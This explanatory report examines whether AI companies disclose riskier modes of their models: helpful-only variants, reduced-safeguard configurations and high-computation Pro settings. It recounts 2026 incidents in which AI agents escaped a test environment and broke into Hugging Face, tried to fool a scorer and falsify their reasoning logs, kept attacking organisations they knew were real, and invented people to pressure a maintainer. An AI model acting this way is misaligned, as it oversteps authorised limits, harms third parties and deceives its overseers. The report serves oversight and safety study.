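# Whether AI companies disclose more capable but riskier modes of their models

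## What is a more capable but riskier mode?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model computes from the text it receives. The company that trained the model, its developer, adds instructions, filters, tools and rules about who may do what, and it can change all of these without changing the weights. So the same model can run as a cautious public chatbot, a slower and stronger paid option, a version for approved security researchers, and an assistant for the developer's own staff that refuses very little.

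The results of a safety test on a public chatbot may not apply to a version with more capability or fewer constraints, and outsiders can only account for this if they know that version exists. In this report, a *configuration* is a model's weights together with the training variant, safeguards, tools, permissions and computation that determine how they run. *Safeguards* are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. A *mode* is a configuration that a company offers or uses as a distinct option, whether or not it has a public name. A *riskier mode* has more capability or fewer constraints than the public default, and therefore more potential for harm. Such a mode may still cause no harm, for example if only a few careful researchers use it.

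Earlier work has also distinguished weights from configuration. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the term "AI systems" rather than "models" because the prompts and databases attached to a model strongly affect what it can do.

### From one set of weights to many configurations

The first layer is the training variant. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called snapshots. They may also make a *helpful-only model*, a variant that follows instructions but lacks the training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests, mostly to test what the model could do if it didn't refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions both. A helpful-only model is related to the public one but has different weights, because refusal training changes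 them.

Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, and the boundary between what it answers and what it declines can move. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so that the boundary can become more conservative for users the company has flagged as high-risk. The boundary can also become less conservative. On October 30, OpenAI published its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a biology model for approved laboratories. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Rosalind-6 has Astra's weights, with no added training data and no new fine-tuning. Yet it refused 9.4% of the questions in a test of biological-risk knowledge, while Astra refused 29.2%.

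A *classifier* is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks or redirects some of them. Developers can switch it off without changing the main model. Classifiers can substantially lower a model's measured skill. When the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detected a cybersecurity task, they handed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, while Mythos 5, the less restricted form, scored far higher.

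Monitoring covers what the model does over a whole task and may involve a person. OpenAI monitors every internal use of Astra that involves tools, alerts staff who can stop the task, and runs a parallel system for customers. Companies disagree about where monitoring begins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework from the coding company Magic that has two headings, *harm refusal* and *output monitoring*, and puts classifiers under *output monitoring*.

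Tools and permissions determine what the model can reach, such as a search engine, a terminal, a bank account or other copies of itself, and how often it must stop and ask. Even a plain search tool can change a test score. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected one of Astra's biology results from 61.6% to 59.2% because the evaluator had left web search on for Astra but not for the models it was compared with. The difference is small, but the original score came from a different configuration than readers would have assumed.

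The last layer is computation per answer. A model can reason for longer, or make several attempts in parallel and combine them, which is how OpenAI made gpt-5-thinking-pro from gpt-5-thinking. It can also divide a task among several agents. In Anthropic's corrected figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.01% with one agent and 82.07% with several on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Using several agents also changes how the work is organised, so the eight-point gain cannot be attributed to computation alone.

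Because the layers are separate, the word "safeguards" can be misleading when it doesn't specify which layer it means. Anthropic's September card describes Mythos 5.1 both as the same model as Fable 5.1 with "more permissive safeguards" and as a model that "has no safeguards". But it also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The most likely explanation is that Mythos keeps its refusal training but lacks some or all of the classifiers. That would make it very different from a helpful-only model, although "no safeguards" would seem to describe both.

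### Five kinds of riskier mode

The most obvious kind is a reduced-safeguard configuration, in which the developer removes or switches off one or more safeguards. The resulting model may be nearly as restricted as the public version or not restricted at all.

High-computation modes leave the safeguards unchanged and use more computation on each answer. *GPT-5.6*, thezvi's commentary on that model's card, describes two such settings that OpenAI added to the model: "Max", which allows more thinking, and "Ultra", which lets the model start sub-agents. Ultra also partly fits a third kind of mode, which gives the model more autonomy by letting it act for longer or with wider permissions before a person looks at the result. OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, are of this third kind. OpenAI added an appendix about them to the Astra card on September 29, almost four weeks after it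 first published the card.

Less readable reasoning does not fit the definition as well. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and overseers read these steps for signs of trouble. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing from its written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI found Astra less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fast Company Middle East relayed reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique in which more of the computation happens in the model's internal state and less in written text. Users cannot switch such a design on or off because it is part of every configuration of the model, including the public default. The useful comparison is therefore with an earlier or alternative design.

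A restricted-access version is a model with fewer limits that the developer supplies only to selected users. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Restricting who can use the model is a safeguard that takes the place of limits on what it will do.

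### A mode of a released model, or a model nobody has released?

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The public could not use GPT-6.1 in any form. Silence about an unreleased model like this raises different questions from silence about a stronger setting of a product that millions already use. The released product has a published safety record, which readers may think covers more than it does.

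Further training makes it harder to tell a mode from a separate model. Rosalind-6 is a mode of Astra by any standard, since the weights are the same. Its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, is harder to classify because OpenAI trained it further from GPT-5.5. OpenAI judged it comparable to GPT-5.5 outside biology, and for that reason left results from other fields out of its card. This is *proxy evaluation*, the use of test results from one configuration as evidence about another that nobody tested. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that GPT-6 Cyber is also a further-trained model, a version of Astra for authorised security work. All three are specialised products for approved customers, and their names don't show which of them share the public model's weights.

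An unreleased model can also become the internal mode of a released one, as Astra did after OpenAI's staff had worked with it before its release. Stix and colleagues define *internal deployment* as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and they expect some advanced systems to remain internal permanently. A workable rule is to count a system as a mode of a released model if outsiders can use any configuration of substantially the same weights. People may disagree about what "substantially" means, and a heavily retrained model should probably be tested separately whatever its name.

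### Capability and risk can rise separately

A model that refuses a question may know the answer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of models whose weights anyone can download, makes this measurable with a simple product:

effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

Compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with, and accuracy is the share of test questions in the dangerous field that it gets right. If a model has an accuracy of 0.6 and complies 5% of the time, the product of the two is 0.03. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95%, the product rises to 0.57, although the model has learned nothing. The experiments had similar results. For biology, most of the original models scored below 0.05. Removing the safeguards raised compliance dramatically while accuracy stayed about the same, and the resulting danger was greater for larger models.

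When extra training removed a model's safeguards, graders typically rated its answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse. A method that suppresses refusal directly, without retraining on harmful examples, barely reduced quality.

Comparing Rosalind-6 with Astra gives a rough check on a current model. Infobae reports that Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% on the biological-risk test and Astra 63.3%, with refusals counted as wrong answers. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model did not refuse gives about 86% for Rosalind-6 and 89% for Astra. This adjustment is crude because the scores use the most common of 32 answers, the refusal rates may have been counted differently, and the questions Astra refused may not be typical. Still, Rosalind-6's 15-point lead seems to reflect a greater willingness to answer rather than greater knowledge.

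A model does little harm if it is willing to do a dangerous task but unable to. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 on running an online influence campaign and found it well below the level needed to run one autonomously. The fully trained model refused the same tasks, and its refusals alone would not have shown whether it was unable to do them or just unwilling.

More computation raises the other factor, accuracy. If accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and compliance stays at 5%, the product goes from 0.03 to 0.04, which is little cause for concern. The risk is greater if someone finds a way around the refusals, because the stronger mode can then provide more accurate answers to harmful requests. The formula doesn't account for autonomy. An agent may be no more accurate or compliant than before but take more steps that no person checks.

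### One invented model, four configurations

Suppose a company releases a single model and runs it in four ways.

| Configuration | Who uses it | Difference from A | Same weights as A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone | None: the public default | Yes |
| B | Anyone | High computation, with every safeguard in place | Yes |
| C | Vetted users | Cyber classifiers off | Yes |
| D | The company's own staff | No refusal training, broad tool access | No: a helpful-only variant |

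B is more capable than A and has the same constraints. C has no knowledge that A lacks, but it gives users the company has vetted more of that knowledge in one field. D combines reduced safeguards with more autonomy. It may be the most dangerous of the four or quite well contained, depending on how many employees can access it and how those employees are monitored.

### System cards, and what disclosure can mean

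Outsiders learn most of what they know about real counterparts of A to D from *system cards*, in which developers report a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers topics including coding skill, user wellbeing, honesty and alignment (whether the model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). Cards can run to more than 200 pages. Some, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), have a chapter on the developer's own use of the model.

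A card usually covers a model or a family of models, so the reader has to find out which configuration each result applies to. Anthropic states in each section of its September card whether it tested Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests on Astra without the system-level safeguards that customers' requests go through, to check that the model behaves acceptably by itself. This is a stricter test than one on the finished product, but it doesn't show how a helpful-only variant would behave.

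The company could disclose that D exists, what it can do, who uses it, which safeguards still apply, and how it did in tests. It could also disclose some of these without the others. For example, a company might publish detailed results from a helpful-only model without saying which employees can use it, or confirm that a mode exists without giving any results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure to evaluators for four types of information: training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations. More detail helps evaluators check a company's claims, but it also puts trade secrets and security at greater risk.

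Who receives the information matters as much as how much is disclosed. At most, the public reads system cards. Customers may need to know about a limit when it affects their work, which a card does not guarantee. Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in the Fable 5 card about measures that make Claude less effective at helping to build rival AI models without telling the user. Regulators can receive information under legal duties. Outside evaluators can get access to the model itself, and Anthropic gives some of them versions with and without harmlessness training. For internal systems, Stix and colleagues propose disclosure to a narrower audience. The developer would write a system card before its own staff start using the model and share it with cleared employees and the relevant government agencies.

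## Why do developers run models with safeguards reduced, and what has happened?

### A refusal hides what a model can do

Developers test helpful-only models before they decide how strong the safeguards should be, because a refusal doesn't show whether a model can do the task.

Removing refusals is one part of *elicitation*, a tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do. The model also needs suitable tools, enough computation and an answer format it can handle. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, argues that companies often do this badly. Some leave out crucial tools, or the model stops too early, so the published score understates what a real user could achieve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the cap on an agent's computation changed its measured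 capability. A low score from a helpful-only model is therefore reassuring only if the rest of the elicitation was also done well.

Testing a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests doesn't show whether the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore recommends that companies test a model both before and after applying safeguards and publish both results, which most companies weren't doing when the paper came out. Its case study found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had a high level of dangerous capabilities and readily complied with harmful requests. Someone who saw only the first result could have assumed that the safeguards worked, and someone who saw only the second could have assumed that the model wasn't capable of serious harm.

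Anthropic reported both for Claude Opus 5 on influence campaigns. Its September card labels results as Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, but a product name doesn't identify which snapshot was tested. A snapshot from before the end of training may be weaker or less careful than the released model.

Developers often leave the refusal training in place and switch off only the filters around the model. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some of these external safeguards, which OpenAI described as common practice in tests of dangerous capabilities.

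Safety researchers also need models with reduced safeguards. To learn why a model misbehaved, they may have to rerun it under the same conditions, which they can't do if a classifier blocks the behaviour. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, asked companies whether they limit access to helpful-only models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. The institute evidently regards these models as a research tool that most employees shouldn't have.

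Developers also run models with reduced safeguards outside safety tests, as part of ordinary engineering. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that research workloads, including training runs, often lack the safeguards it uses for customers. Some of this is unavoidable, since a model in training hasn't finished learning when to refuse.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

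In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other was an internal research model of similar size, used by only a small number of staff, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

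OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that both models had run with reduced cyber refusals and that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled", because the test was meant to measure the models' full skill. According to the technical report, the models ran without OpenAI's production cyber safeguards, system prompts or auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions before they go ahead. Neither account makes clear whether "reduced refusals" involved different weights or only missing filters, so outsiders can't tell how close this configuration was to a helpful-only model.

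OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

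Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and OpenAI had given some of them far more computation than its customers can buy, so good elicitation added to the danger. OpenAI first wrote that the agents were seeking the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

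Later results from OpenAI suggest that the missing safeguards would have made a large difference. The company built a test of how readily its models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of a public product. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the recorded runs that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but they are the closest thing to a comparison of the same models with and without safeguards. They suggest that plain instructions to stay within bounds account for much of the difference.

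The missing safeguards were only one cause. OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs had rewarded it for probing its environment when the expected tools didn't work, and that this probing became more frequent as training went on. In May, agents in training runs were already leaving notes for one another, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. Their tasks included ordinary work such as completing a spreadsheet. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and fixed the problems it had found. It restarted the cyber tests on July 7, and the agents set up a new message board the next day.

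### Claude and the three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company and retrieve secret data. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude, unlike OpenAI's models, did not have to break out of its environment.

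The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products. They still had their safety training, and Anthropic states that they were not helpful-only versions. But refusal training can't offer much protection in an exercise where the assigned task is to attack something.

Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of one company's data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real users could download for about an hour. The package ran on 15 systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

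Anthropic initially considered all this more an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, but later withdrew that view. In a longer assessment, Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as reckless and the reasoning as biased towards continuing. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

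According to the same assessment, the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that guard autonomous coding would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. The lack of classifiers therefore probably mattered most, although Anthropic ran these checks itself, after the incidents.

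The first search also missed a case. In August, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### AISI's tests with the classifiers off

Unlike either company, AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, to measure what models could do under the conditions a real attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models and with the developers' classifiers switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

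The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of Sol's 35 (3%). These rates are a weak basis for ranking the two models because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, later agents reused accounts it had left behind, and errors in the prompt made some runs seem unsolvable. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

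AISI then based a test on the incident, placing OpenAI's models in a simulation with no connection to live systems and counting how often they attacked software outside the scope of their task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on September 28. With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

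These figures compare different models rather than Astra with and without its safeguards, so they can't show how much the missing classifiers contributed. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. Astra may also have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Unlike Sol and GPT-5.5, which never asked for permission before attacking, Astra often did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval.

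OpenAI claims that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, cites OpenAI's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's results and AISI's could both be correct, since the tests were different. The rate of completed attacks depends on skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the more skilled model. But AISI saw more unsanctioned activity from Astra in general, so skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Socket points out that OpenAI's system card, released with the model in early September, described independent tests with simulated attacks of this kind, but the launch announcement did not mention them.

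### What the public knew, and when

Before July 2026, the companies' publications showed that developers and their partners test models with safeguards off, but details were much harder to find. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that they had told the public about either internal research model before it was involved in an incident. OpenAI first called its model a "pre-release model", then corrected this a week later, saying it was an internal prototype that it had never intended to release.

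| Incident | What outsiders could know of the models beforehand | First public account | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, July 11–13 | GPT-5.6 Sol as a product; apparently nothing about the research model | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI identified its models on July 21 | 3 days after the attack ended; 8 days for OpenAI |
| Claude in three organisations, from April | Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 by name; apparently nothing about the research model | Anthropic, July 30 | 6 days after discovery; 3 months or more after the earliest case |
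| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | The released Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, after finding it in August | 6 months or more |
| AISI's runs, July 25–28 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by name, with other safeguards | AISI, by August 4 | About a week |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | Unclear: OpenAI didn't name the models | OpenAI, August 4 | 6 days after Irregular reported it |

The entry on Irregular comes from a separate notice, in which OpenAI (2026) explained that its models, too, had attacked a real website during one of Irregular's exercises, because the fictional target shared a name with a real domain and the environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. OpenAI doesn't give the date of the attack.

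In the July cases, the companies and AISI went public within about a week of understanding what had happened. Most of the delay came before that, because nobody was watching the runs closely enough. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. This suggests the months of silence were more because nobody knew about the intrusions than because anyone was hiding them.

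OpenAI's staff had information about a reduced-safeguard configuration more than two months before the public did. An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in May, and responders saw more of this activity in June, but the public learned of it only in August. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp its significance in early July, and concedes that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

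### Do published tests represent internal use?

At a Washington briefing on September 29 with his colleague Sam Manning, Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI policy think tank GovAI, argued that the incidents reveal a wider problem (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He said that models inside the companies haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Based on the incidents, he thought that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have actually used the model. He called the missing cyber safeguards a potential factor in some of the incidents but didn't name a case. Chan and Manning had just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, so they are not hostile outsiders.

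There is good evidence for part of this. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. OpenAI's hundredfold difference is further evidence. If a model's behaviour changes that much with the prompt and the software around it, testing it under product conditions reveals little about how it will behave in a research environment.

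The incidents are weaker evidence about everyday internal work, such as staff using a model to write code. Almost all of them happened in cybersecurity tests, where someone had told the model to attack a target. The main exception is the May events at OpenAI, which occurred in training. OpenAI has also published at least one test closer to what Chan seems to want. It is a simulation of Astra's behaviour that draws on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The most defensible version of Chan's claim is that a published result holds for the configuration the company tested, and that companies also run other configurations that they test less.

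Manning added that the agents at Hugging Face had tried to alter the records of their own reasoning. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR's and OpenAI's statements may refer to different records, but outsiders can't check. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

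Developers argue that a capability test has to run without safeguards, because otherwise it measures the safeguards instead of the model. Anthropic adds that this is safe only if the model can't get out of the test environment. In 2026, containment failed repeatedly. OpenAI's models found a way out, Irregular's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and AISI had left its internet connection open because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement in time.

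Most of the changes therefore concern the environment and monitoring. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, cut off outbound network access for its research containers and stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. It is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI now says its safeguards must cover development as well as deployment for models with Astra's level of cyber skill. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since introduced monitors that can block a run in progress, and set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

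Testers have continued to run models with safeguards off, and the results since then show why they value it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test that AISI published in December, in which models had to take control of part of a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. With their safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Testers using the public versions might have recorded mostly refusals. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests.

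The network had no security team to respond to the attack, so success there doesn't prove that the models could defeat a well-defended company. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI kept internet access off throughout. AISI had again misconfigured the network, giving the models more initial access than it intended, but this time they couldn't reach anyone outside.

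## Are modes that use more computation tested and documented?

Modes that use more computation normally keep their safeguards, unlike the models in the 2026 incidents, and are available to anyone who pays. OpenAI sells one called "Pro". OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok models, have tested these modes less thoroughly than the ordinary settings of the same models. In place of the missing tests, they rely on results from the ordinary settings, a practice called proxy evaluation.

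### Why several attempts can beat one

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 20% of its attempts. If it makes *n* attempts, and each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

With ten attempts, the chance of at least one right answer rises to 89%, although the weights haven't changed. But the user wants one answer, so a vote, another model or an automatic check has to choose among the ten. A random choice would be right 20% of the time, the same as a single attempt. The last column of the table assumes that the selector finds a right answer 70% of the time when there is one.

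| Attempts | At least one is right | User gets a right answer, random choice | User gets a right answer, 70% selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% | 47% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 20% | 69% |

With this selector, the user's chance can never exceed 70%, however many attempts the model makes. Parallel computation should therefore help most where answers are easy to check. Running a program meant to break into a server shows whether it works, so the selector can be close to perfect. Nobody knows for certain whether a laboratory protocol works until someone has tried it, so the selector has to rely on a model's judgement.

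Real attempts are not independent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes AISI's results on expert-level cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time with one attempt and solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 66.7% chance of success, five attempts would have solved 99.6% of them. Some tasks were probably too hard for the model, so repeating them didn't help much. GPT-5.4, the previous version, went from 52.4% to 71.4%, so it did about as well with five attempts as GPT-5.5 did with one. This comparison is rough because the margins of error are as wide as 20 points.

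The number of attempts also affects what a developer can conclude from failures. When OpenAI first tested its ChatGPT agent on a simulated network attack, the agent failed all 16 times. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the agent succeeded once in 30 attempts at the same task. A model that succeeds on average once in 30 attempts has a 58% chance of failing 16 in a row.

### OpenAI's Pro modes before GPT-5.5

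OpenAI describes Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses parallel computation. Outsiders who have looked into it think the setting collects several lines of reasoning and picks the best, but they are partly guessing.

When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it said the underlying model was o3 and referred readers to the o3 system card for safety details. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, objected that developers call these documents "system" cards because safety depends on more than the model. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches coming, it should say so. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi commentaries, noted that the framework behind the cards is full of test results and that o3-pro's were presumably different, and he wanted to see them on the charts.

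OpenAI did roughly what Brundage had asked for when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It called the safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro and said it had not rerun those tests in the parallel setting.

OpenAI made an exception for biology and tested Pro there too, since parallel computation can raise some scores. Its Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities, and a model counts as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could do this but thought it was close to being able to. The company treated the model as High with or without the parallel setting.

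This is a sensible way to decide what to retest, because a few extra points can matter much more when a model is just below a threshold than when it is far below. In cybersecurity, gpt-5-thinking couldn't solve any of OpenAI's five simulated attacks without hints, so Pro would have needed a big improvement to become worrying. Still, one of those results suggested that the amount of work mattered. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better than the full model, and OpenAI thought this was probably because the full model typically spent less time on each problem.

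OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, and critics found no separate safety results for either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the ordinary reasoning model. OpenAI may well have relied on the same reasoning as before, or tested Pro internally without publishing the results, but outsiders could not tell.

### An accidental test, and a correction

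Two safety researchers found the gap by accident. They were evaluating Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and wanted to compare it with GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions. Claude Opus 4.6, which was running the tests for them, tested GPT-5.2 Pro instead and spent $6,000 of their computing budget.

The scores were much higher than the researchers expected. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 78% without tools, comparable to Opus 4.6 with tools. They found no official result to compare this with. When GPT-5.4 Pro came out, they argued in an online post that it was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of dangerous work, including biological research and running cyberattacks, and that OpenAI had released it without publishing any safety tests. They guessed that GPT-5.2 Pro, which also had no published safety tests, had been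 the strongest model for biology with possible harmful uses for at least two months, until Opus 4.6 came out.

The researchers based their argument largely on GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on some general capability tests, which OpenAI had published. They inferred that it would also lead on tests of virology and other sensitive subjects, but they had not run those tests. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's existing safeguards, such as its classifiers for biological and chemical weapons, would still apply.

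Readers then pointed out that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, that other people had already complained about it, and that OpenAI had explained its reasoning in the GPT-5 card. They also noted that Pro was probably extra software around GPT-5.4 Thinking rather than a separate model. The researchers added a prominent correction, apologised for not searching harder and withdrew their claim that nobody had noticed the problem. They conceded that "best system" might be more accurate than "best model", but still recommended that a small independent team test such releases quickly.

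The correction makes the omission look much less like the release of an untested model, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI measured GPT-5 Pro on biology and published nothing comparable for the next two versions the critics examined. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology, and may have seen less need for a second measurement of a model already above that threshold. That would be reasonable, but Brundage had wanted the company to put this kind of explanation in writing.

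### What changed with GPT-5.5 Pro

In April 2026, OpenAI again used the phrase "strong proxies", but added that it tests Pro separately when it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This time it published some of the results.

One of the tests consists of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in writing. Experts set a baseline of 80%. GPT-5.5 scored below this when OpenAI excluded refusals, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI has since described the test as having 60 questions, so Pro answered 49 correctly, one more than the baseline requires. That margin is too small to mean much, but someone who had only the base model's score would have wrongly placed Pro below the baseline. The mistake would have been harmless here because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology.

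The gap was larger on a test of biochemistry:

| Configuration | Score | Difference from GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30.97% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.32% | +1.35 points |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.26% | +8.29 points |

Switching on Pro therefore added about five times as much as moving from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. OpenAI had decided in advance that a jump of 30% between models would need further investigation, and both configurations were well below that. The table has no figure for GPT-5.4 Pro, so it doesn't show how much Pro mode improved between versions.

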